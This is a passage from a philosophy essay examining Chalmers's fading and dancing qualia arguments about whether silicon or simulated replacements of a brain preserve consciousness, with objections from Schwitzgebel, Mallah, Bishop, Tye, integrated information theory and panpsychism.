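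Godfrey-Smith expects the way we talk about consciousness to change. Viruses have some of the capacities of living things and lack others. Biologists could once have insisted that a virus is either alive or not, but it is now more useful to describe its capacities. The phrase "something it is like" also seems to allow only a yes or a no, and he thinks we should discount this as a quirk of language.

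In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers says that it makes no sense to call a mental state partly conscious. He identifies consciousness with the brain-wide broadcasting of information, which he says is all-or-nothing in humans. Other animals have systems that resemble ours more or less closely, in different respects. Nothing in the way we apply the concept of consciousness to ourselves determines how close the resemblance must be for an animal to count as conscious, so he concludes that there is no fact about whether those animals are conscious. He adds that this doesn't matter, because once we know how an animal's mind works, there is no further property to discover. A biological theorist who wanted to say the same about Joe would have to give up the idea that Joe might be missing something important.

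The indeterminacy might even extend to Robot. The philosopher David Papineau, whose view Schwitzgebel discusses, suggests that our concept of consciousness doesn't settle whether it refers to a neural property or to the functional property that always accompanies it in people. He compares it to a community's word for whale oil. When the community later starts using a petroleum product with the same look and uses, the word may never have been precise enough to settle whether it covers the new product. If "conscious" is similarly imprecise, we should add a sixth sharpening, on which organization alone is sufficient. Every system in the series, including Robot, has E on that sharpening, so "Robot is conscious" becomes neither true nor false, rather than false. Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness is indeterminate in this way, because he thinks that our clear examples of experience share one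 obvious property and that "consciousness" refers to it.

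## Switching between neurons and chips

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where Dave sees red, and Chalmers grants that the fading qualia argument can't rule this out. On a colour wheel, red is at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, blue at 240 and magenta at 300. In an invented example, each tenth of the brain that the surgeon replaces turns every hue back by 12 degrees. When half the brain has been replaced, the red uniforms look magenta and the yellow ones look red. To Robot, the red uniforms look blue and the yellow ones look magenta.

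No system in this series is wrong in the way Joe is. The two uniforms stay 60 degrees apart on the color wheel, so each system is right that they look different, and the colors it experiences can be as intense as it says. The halfway system has a milder inversion than Robot's.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) describes a principle that explains the difference. He holds that the structure of experience, such as how similar two colors look or how intense a sound is, corresponds to structure in the information the brain uses for speech and action. Joe would violate this principle, but turning the wheel would not, because it changes only what each color is like in itself. Chalmers therefore needs another argument against inverted qualia.

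### Ten steps from red to blue

He starts with the systems that are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent silicon. Let D be the difference between the experiences at the two ends, d₁ to d₁₀ the differences between neighbors, and j the largest difference that an attentive person could fail to notice. Then

D ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀

If none of the ten differences were larger than j, D could be at most 10j. Red and blue differ by much more than that, so at least one pair of neighbors must differ noticeably. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that one member of this pair, A, sees red and the other, B, sees blue.

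A and B are physically alike except in one region, at most a tenth of the brain, which is neural in A and silicon in B. A surgeon builds a copy of B's silicon circuit and installs it in A's head as a backup. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of the brain, so their states keep matching, but only one sends signals back, and a switch determines which.

Before the surgeon flips the switch, the person is A, with an idle piece of silicon that plays no part in A's processing. After the flip, the person is B, with an idle piece of neural tissue. B sees blue where A sees red, so an apple must go from looking red to looking blue while the person is watching it. If the surgeon keeps flipping the switch, the two colors alternate, which is why Chalmers calls the scenario *dancing qualia*.

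The rest of the brain receives the same signals whichever circuit is active. The person therefore doesn't jump, exclaim or even lose track of a thought, and would say that the apple had looked red all along. Chalmers finds this incredible, because he thinks we can notice a significant change in our experience when we are paying attention. He compares denying this to the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, which is coherent but not worth taking seriously.

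He also argues that if such changes could go unnoticed, the colors we experience might be switching back and forth now. The molecules in our neurons change all the time, and we can expect evolution to keep the neurons' functions stable, but not properties that make no difference to function. This is a serious worry for a theory on which the color someone sees depends on exact molecular details. It is less serious for a theory that requires only living neurons, because a neuron stays alive when it exchanges some of its molecules.

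### Why a tenth?

Swapping half the brain at once might create a new person, whom we wouldn't expect to notice that the previous person had seen red. Chalmers thinks that swapping 20 or 25 percent might avoid this problem. But smaller swaps require more steps, and a mild inversion can then be spread across steps that are each too small to notice. If each swap replaces a fraction f of the brain, and j is the largest change that goes unnoticed, an inversion of total size D can escape the argument whenever D is no larger than j/f.

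| Share of the brain swapped | Largest inversion that can escape | Is it still the same person? |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 2j | doubtful |
| one quarter | 4j | perhaps |
| one tenth | 10j | plausibly |
| one twentieth | 20j | more plausibly |

Chalmers gives the example of a dark red and a slightly darker red with nine shades between them, where no one can tell any shade from the next. The argument would not rule out an isomorph that saw the darker red. He adds that color experience probably depends mostly on a small part of the visual cortex. If so, one small swap would produce the whole inversion, and the argument would rule out all inversions except those too slight to notice.

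He admits three other loopholes:

- **Attention.** Colors at the edge of vision might change without our noticing if we weren't attending to them. But they would presumably have to change back whenever we did attend to them, and Chalmers finds such a law very unattractive.
- **Speed.** A circuit from a much faster or slower isomorph wouldn't work in A's head. The surgeon could use a version that ran at A's speed, so the argument leaves open only the possibility that a change of speed itself inverts colors.
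- **History.** Perhaps a person born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the North sees red. Flipping a switch can't change where someone was born. Chalmers replies that the distant past would then have to affect present experience without leaving any physical trace.

These answers all rely on the claim that the necessary laws would be arbitrary. That objection is reasonable, but it rests on a preference for simple laws, which supports organizational invariance even without the switching scenario.

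### From vivid to tepid

The switch can also be used to argue against absent qualia. If experience fades from Dave to Robot, at least one of the ten pairs of neighbors must differ noticeably in vividness. On the invented scale used for Joe, where vividness falls evenly from 10 to 0, switching the tenth of the brain that differs between stages 40 and 50 would change vividness from 6 to 5 and back. A less even decline would include a larger jump. The person would keep describing bright red uniforms while the colors went from vivid to tepid and back.

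In 1995 Chalmers considered this an order of magnitude harder to accept than Joe's case, because the person with the switch fails to notice a sudden and striking change, whereas Joe is unaware of a steady condition.

However, the switch doesn't produce this result on every theory that allows absent qualia. Suppose experience ends all at once at some point in the series. A switch that spans that point would turn off the person's whole experience, leaving no conscious subject to notice the change. Mogensen likewise distinguishes unnoticed gaps in experience from the dancing cases, in which the person is conscious throughout.

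Mogensen's own proposal also avoids dancing qualia. However we make the word "brain" precise, flipping the switch either leaves Dave's experience unchanged or removes all of it, so he never determinately has a faded experience. Mogensen says the switch doesn't threaten his reply, because Chalmers uses it to rule out faded experience and Mogensen's series doesn't contain any.

### Two ways to read "the experience changes"

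Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, agree that it would be very implausible for one person to have dancing qualia and report no change. But they think Chalmers has not shown that anyone would experience the dance. The claim that the experience changes when the surgeon flips the switch has two readings:

1. The experience after the flip differs from the experience before it. (This is a *change of experience*.)
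2. Some system experiences the change from red to blue. (This is an *experience of change*.)

The first reading follows from the assumption that the silicon circuit produces an experience of blue. They hold that the person's silence is surprising only on the second reading, and that Chalmers moves from the first to the second without an argument.

Van Heuveln and colleagues call the system with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the system with the silicon one SiliBob. The two share a body and the rest of a brain, and the switch determines which of them is connected. They give three reasons to think that SiliBob doesn't experience a change when the surgeon switches to silicon.

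The first concerns memory. To notice that the apple has changed color, SiliBob has to recall how it looked before. They argue that the brain reconstructs past experiences, using some of the same mechanisms that produced them, rather than storing and retrieving them. SiliBob's mechanisms are silicon, so he *remembers* the apple as blue too.

Their second reason is a variation in which the switch destroys the whole brain and instantly replaces it with a copy made of the other material. SiliBob's experience would then be the same as if CarboBob had never existed, so he wouldn't experience a change. They think the original case seems different only because we imagine a viewer in the unreplaced part of the brain, looking at colors that the visual cortex sends it.

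The third argument combines these ideas. Any experience of change would have to correspond to some physical state of SiliBob. But his state just after the flip is the same as if he had been connected all along, in which case he would have had no change to experience.

Chalmers replies that what matters is whether a single person is present throughout. This is why he made the swap small, and he is willing to reduce it to 5 percent or less. He needs one person whose experiences change, but that person doesn't have to notice the change, since the failure to notice is what he finds absurd. This seems right. A person can lose the entire visual cortex to a stroke and still be the same person, so replacing a small part of it shouldn't create someone new.

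The point about memory is harder to answer, because it applies even if there is only one person. After the flip, the apple looks blue and the person remembers it as having looked blue, so they correctly judge that the two colors match. Their only mistake is about how the apple looked a second ago. That seems a much more ordinary failure than Joe's, since he is wrong about how the uniforms look to him while he is staring at them.

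This defense works only if the swapped circuit also produces the remembered color. If the memory depends on neurons that the surgeon left alone, the person has a red memory image, sees a blue apple, and judges that they look the same, which is as bad as Joe's mistake. The defense also helps less with absent qualia. A person whose colors have just become tepid may remember the earlier colors as tepid too, but still wrongly judges that colors look vivid now.

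In a note in *The Character of Consciousness* (2010), Chalmers reversed his ranking of the two arguments. Mogensen cites the note but doesn't report why Chalmers changed his mind. Reliance on memory would be a good reason, though it may not have been his. To reject dancing qualia, we have to trust people to compare their present experience with a past one, while in Joe's case we only have to trust them to judge what they are experiencing now.

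### The same signals and a spare circuit

People do overlook large changes in front of them. In some experiments, a participant is talking to a stranger, a different person takes the stranger's place after a brief interruption, and the participant carries on with the conversation. But the participants could have noticed the change if they had known what to look for. Telling A about the switch wouldn't help, because A would look carefully at the apple and report the same steady red.

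Schwitzgebel gives a different explanation in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. As with Joe, introspection receives its usual signals, so we should expect it to miss the change. He compares this to looking at a green tree 50 feet away. If someone replaces the tree with a red one and installs a device that turns the red light green before it reaches you, you will still think the tree is green, even if your eyesight is excellent.

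Experience may instead depend on the part of the brain that introspects. The surgeon would then have to swap that part, and Schwitzgebel thinks the person would lack the concepts or memory needed to register the difference. He suggests that something similar happens when a shade of maroon looks slightly different after a blink. He acknowledges that the change from red to green in his version of the case is far larger, and that our concepts are precise enough to distinguish the two colors. The comparison therefore shows only that experience can change without the person being able to register the change.

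Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, objects that Chalmers's premise already contains his conclusion. Harnad argues that if feeling is a physical property like heat, the person losing it might be the only one able to detect the change, and couldn't do anything to reveal it. This resembles Searle's trapped patient, and Chalmers can give the same reply, that the brain's processing leaves no room for the person to think that anything has happened. But Harnad is right that the thought experiment rules out any outward sign of a change by design. Chalmers says that if he had the operation, he would report a constant red and become even more convinced of his view. His report would not be evidence either way, and the same is true of a perfect isomorph's report in Schneider's chip test.

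Schwitzgebel also points out that a brain with a switch and a spare circuit is organized slightly differently from a brain without them. If consciousness depends on the whole system, installing the backup might change the person's experience, so we couldn't assume that A still sees red before the flip or that the person sees just what B sees afterwards. He calls this a quibble and sets it aside. The problem would help an opponent only if the extra parts made the two experiences alike. Otherwise, the colors would still differ between the two positions of the switch, and the person would still fail to notice the change.

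### For someone who already accepts Joe

An opponent may accept that Joe could fail to notice his experience fading, because slow changes are easy to miss. That explanation doesn't apply to the switch, because the change is immediate and the person is watching for it. It is also harder to say of this person than of Joe that they have always used "bright red" for a duller color, because they saw vivid red a moment ago.

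Block and Schwitzgebel have another reason for not finding Joe absurd. They think a person's judgments can stay the same while the experience differs, although Block considers this a failure of introspection. On their view, the person judges "this is vivid red" in both positions of the switch, correctly with the neurons and incorrectly with the chips. Someone who makes the same judgment both times would be expected to judge that nothing has changed. For them, flipping the switch turns Joe's error on and off, and this gives little additional reason to believe that silicon preserves experience.

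The switch matters more to someone who thinks that silicon would have experiences as rich as ours but different in quality. That person doesn't have to accept that a case like Joe's is possible, since a system whose experience is between red and blue need not be badly wrong about what it is experiencing. With the switch, however, they must either accept that an attentive person's experience of an apple could change from red to blue without the person noticing, or explain the failure to notice as a failure of memory.

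## How far the argument reaches beyond the replaced brain

The fading qualia argument does not depend on silicon. Chalmers applies it to isomorphs of any size, shape or material, provided that a series of systems with the same organization links them to a conscious brain. He even applies it to crowds like the one Block had used to cast doubt on functionalism.

### From chips to clerks

Suppose the surgeon replaces Dave's neurons with tiny people, each of whom sends the signals that one neuron would have sent. The people could also be of ordinary size, working outside the head and communicating by radio. By the end of the series, a population of people is running Dave's body. Chalmers thinks his reasoning about Joe also applies to the half-converted systems in this series.

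He then has one worker take over a colleague's job as well as their own, keeping a written record of the state of each component. This continues until a single person does all the work, as in Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers concludes that the system would still have experiences, even if its organization now existed only among marks on paper. The worker wouldn't share those experiences, being only "a sort of causal facilitator".

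A clerk with two slips of paper, marked A and B, could replace the two flag-wavers, Ana and Ben. At each step the clerk reads both slips, writes B's old value on A, and writes the opposite of A's old value on B. If someone secretly changes slip B, slip A will be different at the next step, just as Ana's flag would have been. The slips depend on each other as the rules require, but only through the clerk.

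Dave's clerk would be extremely slow. If updating each of 10¹¹ records takes one second, and a full round of updates corresponds to a millisecond in Dave's brain, then a round takes about 3,200 years and one second of the basketball game takes more than three million years. Chalmers defines functional organization by which states follow which, not by how long they last, so the slowness doesn't by itself break the isomorphism. But in a half-replaced brain, the remaining neurons would keep firing while the clerk worked, so someone would first have to slow them down by the same factor. An opponent could say that experience stops when a brain runs too slowly. In that case we could slow Dave down gradually, and unless his experience vanished suddenly, he would at some point be praising bright colors, very slowly, when his experience of them had already faded.

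People who accept that Robot is conscious may also have to accept that the paperwork is conscious, depending on why they accept it about Robot. Those who were persuaded by the implausibility of Joe's error have no obvious reason to treat the paperwork differently, because the same error occurs among the half-merged workers. Someone who instead thinks silicon can feel because chips act on one another directly and all at once, as neurons do, can deny that the clerk's paperwork is conscious, but must then explain what happens to experience as the jobs merge. Someone who finds conscious paperwork more absurd than a person being wrong about their own color experiences should give up the accuracy premise and continue to deny that the paperwork is conscious.

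### A copy with no past

Michael Tye accepts the argument's conclusion for the replaced brain but not for a crowd of people organized to function like a brain. His chapter "Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips" and Block's reply, "Fading Qualia: A Response to Michael Tye", both appeared in a 2019 volume on Block's work. PEL's *Ep. 223* (2019), a podcast interview with Block, describes Tye's chapter as a variation on Chalmers's argument.

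In a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Phillips (2022) reports that Tye compares the crowd with a person whose neurons are replaced one by one with silicon parts and with a traveler from another of Block's examples. The traveler explores a region where aliens smaller than elementary particles have built spacecraft that imitate our chemical elements. Eventually, the traveler's body consists largely of these spacecraft. Tye thinks that the traveler and the person with silicon parts are conscious but the crowd isn't. He infers that experience depends on both history and function.

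Tye supports his verdict on the crowd with moral intuitions. He thinks there would be nothing wrong with dismantling the system after an hour, and that it would hardly be tragic if its artificial body fell into a coma. He also compares the system to a large corporation like Apple, which he thinks literally has mental states but has experiences only metaphorically. Block complains that Tye appeals to "plausibility" at every crucial point of his discussion of the silicon case, and counts ten variants of the word.

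Phillips's more damaging objection is that Tye never makes clear how closely the crowd matches a brain. If it matches only as broadly as a corporation does, we can explain why it lacks experience without mentioning history, because the traveler and the silicon patient share our detailed organization and the crowd doesn't. But Tye also describes a crowd with one person for each neuron. That crowd is nothing like a corporation, and it is much less obvious that it feels nothing.

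Block agrees with Tye that the crowd has no experience, but he says this is because it lacks the biological mechanisms that underlie experience in us. He also rejects the accuracy premise, which he thinks Tye shares with Chalmers. Phillips asks why Block singles out the biological level. Block has argued that we know we have brains and qualia, but we also know that we consist of elementary particles and process information. Phillips thinks that, other things being equal, we should prefer the most general theory that fits the evidence, which favors organization over biology.

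If a system's history affects its experience, a gradually replaced person and a newly built copy could differ in experience even if they matched chip for chip. Chalmers says that a fading series can vary a system's history, though a switch can't. One way is to vary how many neurons are replaced at a time. A hundred surgeons could each convert one of a hundred physically identical Daves to silicon. The first replaces a single neuron at a time, the next uses slightly larger batches, and so on up to the last, who replaces the entire brain at once, which amounts to building a new one inside Dave's skull. All hundred results are physically the same.

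Suppose the system made neuron by neuron has vivid experience and the one made all at once has none. Then, if surgeons replace neurons in batches of different sizes, either a slightly larger batch eliminates vivid experience entirely or some surgeons produce systems with faded experience that call their colors bright. Tye could hardly welcome either result if he thinks Joe's error is impossible. The same reasoning threatens his verdict on the crowd, because a population that took over from Dave's neurons one at a time would have the same kind of history as the silicon patient.

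Someone who thinks that history also determines what a thought is about, as some philosophers do, has a way out. On that view, the new copy's internal states haven't had time to acquire a meaning, so it has no beliefs about its colors and therefore no false ones. But this means giving up the functional account of judgment.

### A run with no alternatives

A recording of Dave's brain activity creates a problem for functionalists, because they usually deny that playing it back would produce experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, examines the problem using a simple machine that Alan Turing described. Its wheel makes a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp is on when the wheel is in position 3.

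| Position now | Next position, brake off | Next position, brake on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

If the wheel starts at 1 and nobody applies the brake, its first six positions are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Removing the brake beforehand would not change what happens. A counter that counts from 1 to 6 can stand in for the wheel if we label 1 and 4 "position 1", 2 and 5 "position 2", and 3 and 6 "position 3". The philosopher Hilary Putnam used such labels to argue that every open physical system, even a rock, realizes every machine of this kind that takes no input.

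Chalmers answers that the counter matches only one run of the machine. It doesn't do what the wheel would do if someone applied the brake, so it doesn't share the wheel's organization. Two lamps on a timer don't share the organization of Ana and Ben for the same reason.

Bishop uses the fading qualia argument against this answer. He imagines a robot that looks at a red square and keeps reporting its color, running a program that copies the fine-grained organization of a conscious being. An engineer deletes, one at a time, the branches of the program that this run never takes, until the robot can go through only one sequence of states, like clockwork. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting unused instructions could affect what the robot experiences, so he concludes that if the original robot sees red, the clockwork robot does too. He argues that any open physical system would then have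 the same experiences, because we can match its states to the robot's. He takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah restates the series with components that play back a fixed sequence of states and ignore their inputs. Ana and Ben could do this by following written lists. Ana's list is down, down, up, up, and Ben's is down, up, up, down. For four beats their flags move as before, but if someone holds Ben's flag down, Ana no longer responds. Halfway through the series, Ana is following her list while Ben is still watching her flag.

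On a web page of replies to critics, Chalmers says the clockwork process would plausibly destroy the system's beliefs bit by bit. The fading qualia argument needs a subject whose beliefs stay the same while its experience fades, so it doesn't apply to this process. Bishop had tried to show that sensitivity to input can't be essential to experience. He argued that if the robot's camera jammed and kept sending an image of a red square, the program would run as usual and the robot's experience would be unchanged. Chalmers answers that a blind person has also lost some sensitivity to input, but still has thoughts that would have gone differently in other circumstances. He thinks sighted and blind people are conscious, and that a humanoid preprogrammed to go through one series of brain states is not.

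Whether something is measuring depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, which may make it seem less odd that experience should too. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a 20-degree room gives the right reading, but it isn't measuring anything, because it would have given the same reading in a freezer. Similarly, if seeing red is partly a matter of telling red from other colors, a system that would have said "red" whatever it was looking at isn't seeing red. Bishop can reply that experience, unlike measurement, seems simply to go on at a time. Chalmers admits that it is hard to see how mere sensitivity to other circumstances could make a difference to experience, but says it is hard to see how *any* physical property could. He thinks laws connect physical properties with experience, and such laws could involve dispositions.

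### Half a recording

Suppose that, in the middle of the series, half of Dave's neurons, scattered at random through his brain, replay a log of the game. As long as everything goes as it did in the log, he makes all of Dave's remarks. If a friend asks a question that isn't in the log, half of his brain starts to respond while the other half keeps replaying the log, and he probably talks gibberish. We can reasonably doubt that he believed what he was saying before the question, so Chalmers can use the same reply here and deny that this is a case like Joe's.

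The reply is less convincing if the recordings are confined to one region. Mallah points out that the parts of the brain responsible for beliefs could stay intact while other areas were replaced. Suppose that only Dave's visual areas replay the log. The rest of his brain works normally, so he can answer an unexpected question and think about the answer. It also receives the usual signals from the visual areas, so he judges that the uniforms look bright red. If color experience requires visual areas that would have responded differently to other colors, he has no color experience and his judgment is false. A functionalist who says this accepts that a conscious, clear-headed person can be wrong about everything he seems to see.

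Chalmers could say that this person is impaired. If a streaker ran across the court, Joe would notice at once, but this person wouldn't see the streaker and would keep describing the scene in the log. He doesn't share Dave's organization, so the accuracy premise doesn't cover him.

That difference matters, but the example still weakens the case against Joe. The person with recorded vision reasons as well as Dave does until something departs from the log, and a misleading signal from his visual areas explains his mistake. Schwitzgebel explains Joe's mistake the same way. To treat the two cases differently, Chalmers has to claim that introspection fails only when organization changes. Block objects that this assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

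Mallah also thinks that a committed dualist can copy Chalmers's reply. If beliefs can disappear during a series of replacements while behavior in the run stays the same, perhaps they also disappear when chips replace neurons. This argument seems weaker, because losing the ability to deal with anything new is a good reason to doubt that someone still has beliefs, but Joe hasn't lost any abilities. The dualist would have to hold that beliefs consist partly of experience, as Yetter-Chappell does.

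### Taking parts away

Mallah, who describes himself as a reductive functionalist, thinks the replaying components are a distraction. He suggests removing parts of the brain altogether and giving the rest, at its cut edges, exactly the signals the missing parts would have sent. The rest then works just as it would have in the whole brain. Judging this case doesn't require a theory of silicon, because there is nothing where the missing parts were.

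He argues that experience couldn't stay the same as the brain shrank to nothing, and that it wouldn't plausibly vanish all at once. It would have to become *partial*. His illustration is a person adding two numbers:

- The whole brain thinks "23 plus 45 equals 68. I didn't need to carry the one."
- The partial brain thinks "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_. I didn't need to carry the one."

The partial brain has no thought about 3 plus 5, but it doesn't notice a gap. The part that deals with tens needs only information about whether there is anything to carry, which the artificial signals supply. The partial brain therefore assumes that it has added two two-digit numbers. The remaining thoughts don't have to be faint or blurred, although Mallah allows that experience might also become fuzzier.

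If experience disappears this way, it need not dim as Chalmers imagines for Joe. A biological theorist could say that only Joe's living neurons contribute experience, so Joe has some of Dave's experiences in full and lacks the rest. Mallah doesn't defend that theory, but he offers this reply as a way for opponents of functionalism to resist the argument. Joe's reports of the missing experiences would still be false. Mallah accepts that a partial brain with its belief center intact and its visual system gone would wrongly think it was having visual experiences. He concludes that a conscious system can be badly wrong about its experience, and that the basis of Chalmers's argument is mistaken.

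Chalmers could again answer that the subject is impaired, this time because it is missing half its brain. That answer fits the wording of his premise. But the remaining half is doing everything it did before, and if it could introspect then, it is hard to say what is wrong with it now. The partial brain is probably the clearest case in which good introspective machinery would give a false result because of what lies outside it.

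The case relies on Mallah's assumption that visual experience goes when the visual system goes. Phillips also discusses Hakwan Lau and Richard Brown's chapter in the 2019 volume. Lau and Brown defend a theory on which a state is conscious because the brain represents itself as being in that state. They cite rare patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome who have visual hallucinations despite damage to the primary visual cortex. They argue that the brain's representations of its own states produce these hallucinations, without the visual representations that those states would normally involve. If they are right, a partial brain that believed it was seeing red might actually experience red. On a theory like Mogensen's neural holism, it might have no experience at all, because the brain-wide pattern is gone.

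### When the physical wiring matters

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a principled reason for thinking that a simulated brain would feel nothing. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how far the parts of a system influence one another as a whole while each keeps a distinct role. A system whose parts affect one another in loops can have a high Φ, while a system in which signals only pass forward has a Φ of zero, even if it produces the same outputs with more components. For a computer running a brain simulation, the theory applies this measure to the physical components, not the simulated neurons. Neurons in a brain form dense loops, but each transistor in a conventional computer depends on only a few others, so Tononi and Christof Koch expect the computer to amount to many tiny systems with very low Φ. They conclude that it would have negligible experience,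 even while running a perfect simulation of someone's neurons and synapses.

The replacement series bears directly on a biological theory, but it has to be altered before it bears on integrated information theory, because chips that sat in the brain and kept its loops might also keep Φ high. For this reason, *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) describes tiny robots that send each neuron's inputs to an outside computer and pass back the result. As more neurons move to the computer, so do the connections between them, and the physical loops gradually disappear.

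The theory gives a reason for treating some replacements differently from others:

| Replacement | Same states in this run? | Same responses in other circumstances? | Same physical loops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips wired like the neurons | yes | yes | roughly |
| One clerk with written records | yes, very slowly | yes | no |
| A simulation on an outside computer | yes | yes | no |
| A replay of a log | yes | no | no |

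Chalmers's principle applies to every case except the replay. A supporter of integrated information theory can accept that the chips preserve consciousness and deny that the other cases do. The outside computer resembles the clerk because its stored numbers affect one another only through a processor that looks them up and changes them.

As Shanahan's computer replaces more neurons, Φ falls, so integrated information theory implies that the person's experience fades, like Joe's, while their reports stay the same. Michael Cerullo made a similar point in "The Problem with Phi" (2015), arguing that the theory is vulnerable to the fading and dancing qualia arguments because it isn't a form of computational functionalism.

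Shanahan chooses Tononi as the patient. The fully simulated Twin Tononi doesn't know about the procedure and keeps defending integrated information theory. When someone shows him a scan of his brain, he can refuse to believe it, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Tononi and Koch have written that one's own consciousness is the one thing a person can be certain of, so Shanahan expects the twin to keep that certainty and give up the objection. To save the theory, the real Tononi would have to say that his twin was wrong about being conscious.

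A defender of the theory can say so. The twin's change of mind is predictable from his organization whether or not he has experiences, so it is no more informative than the reports in Schneider's chip test.

Shanahan also proposes a bet. Someone turns Tononi into his twin, tortures the twin, wipes the memory of it and restores the biological brain. According to the theory, nobody suffers. Shanahan guesses that no supporter of the theory, however poor, would agree to this for $10,000.

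He may be right, but a refusal would show only that the person wasn't sure. Suppose someone would want at least a million dollars to undergo real torture and is 95 percent confident that the twin feels nothing. That person would want at least $50,000 to accept a 5 percent chance of real torture, so it makes sense to turn down $10,000 and still believe the theory.

Shanahan's objection about self-knowledge is more serious. If Tononi knows that he is conscious, his consciousness should help to explain why he says so. Yet he doesn't measure the Φ of his brain before he speaks, and his twin says the same things because of corresponding causes. Shanahan describes a system that could legitimately claim to know that it is conscious. Unlike a human brain, it would calculate its own Φ, and if engineers replaced its parts with digital ones, it would correctly announce that it was no longer conscious.

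A supporter of integrated information theory could answer that the loops in Tononi's brain help to cause what he says, even though a computer could produce the same words without them. The loops do help, but his speech depends on which signals they carry, and the computer supplies those signals too. The supporter can also borrow Chalmers's reply about his zombie twin, that the experience itself justifies Tononi's belief. The theory is then no worse off here than Chalmers's view, except that Chalmers has the advantage that his laws make reports of experience true in the simulation as well.

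Shanahan isn't trying to establish functionalism. He thinks the mathematics of Φ may be useful without the claims about what consciousness really is. He also thinks people will work out whether to treat human-level artificial intelligence as conscious by observing it and interacting with it.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel put the difficulty in general form in *Falsification and consciousness* (2021). To test a theory of consciousness, researchers compare the experience that it predicts from what is going on inside a system with the experience that they infer from the system's reports or behavior. Suppose two systems give the same report, r, but have different insides, x₁ and x₂, and the theory predicts different experiences for them:

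predicted(x₁) ≠ predicted(x₂)

Because the two systems give the same reports, the researchers infer that they have the same experience. The theory predicts a different experience for each, so at least one of its predictions conflicts with that inference. A theory can avoid this by tying its predictions strictly to reports, but then no test of this kind could refute it.

For a biological theory, Dave and Robot are such a pair. Someone who holds the theory will answer that we shouldn't infer experience from Robot's report. Kleiner and Hoel's reasoning therefore can't show that Robot is conscious, but it does show that if a theorist rejects reports whenever they conflict with the theory, experiments on such systems can't count against the theory.

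### Particles with an inner nature

Chalmers is also sympathetic to panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of the whole physical world. Physics describes how particles behave but not what they are like in themselves. Panpsychists suppose that this intrinsic nature is mental. On a weaker version, it isn't conscious but gives rise to experience when particles are arranged in the right way. The view is attractive because it lets experience belong to the physical world and have effects there. When we imagine a zombie world, we would then be imagining particles that behave like ours but have a different inner nature.

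In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Sebastián argues that the reasons for this view conflict with the reasons for organizational invariance. A neuron and a chip contain different numbers of particles in different arrangements. If experience depends on the intrinsic nature of particles, replacing Dave's neurons would probably change or remove his experience, which would make organizational invariance false. But if his experience stays the same however the surgeon rebuilds him, the nature of the particles seems to have nothing to do with what he experiences.

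A panpsychist could suggest that the particles' nature explains why there is any experience, while organization determines whether it is an experience of red or blue. Sebastián replies that this leaves panpsychists without an answer to the argument that attracted them to the view. We could still conceive of a world with the same particles as ours, including their inner nature, in which people saw blue where we see red. So the physical facts, even with the particles' inner nature added, would not determine what anyone experiences.

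This objection is strong against panpsychists who want the nature of matter to explain every feature of experience. It is weaker against those who accept basic laws about how organization shapes experience, as Chalmers does when he defends organizational invariance. But someone who needs such laws anyway has less reason to become a panpsychist.

Sebastián's other argument uses a "semi-zombie world" with two kinds of particles. They behave identically, but only one kind can give rise to experience. Marta, who lives there, has a brain made of the right kind and a terrible headache. A surgeon installs a copy of her pain circuit made of the other kind, with a switch between the two circuits. When the copy is connected, the headache disappears, but Marta notices no change and keeps complaining. This world is physically indistinguishable from ours. Sebastián concludes that a panpsychist can't rule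 out that we live in it, and so has no grounds for thinking that fading and dancing qualia don't occur.

Chalmers no longer finds the switch persuasive, according to conference remarks that Sebastián reports when discussing the example. He said that dancing qualia require only momentary errors, however large, which the massive switching in the brain at that moment could explain, whereas fading qualia require huge errors that persist. Sebastián replies that the surgeon can leave the copy connected, so that Marta is wrong about her headache all afternoon.

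Sebastián's argument relies on a demanding standard of evidence, though. He assumes that a fact is not evidence for a hypothesis if it is compatible with a relevant possibility in which the hypothesis is false. He compares his case to David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and says that in a debate about the laws of nature we can't ignore worlds where it doesn't. By that standard we would have no evidence for any law of nature. Chalmers claims only that fading qualia are improbable, and he can reply that a world with two kinds of particles that no experiment could tell apart is needlessly complicated. But panpsychism allows for the extra kind of particle, and panpsychists can't use physics to rule it out.
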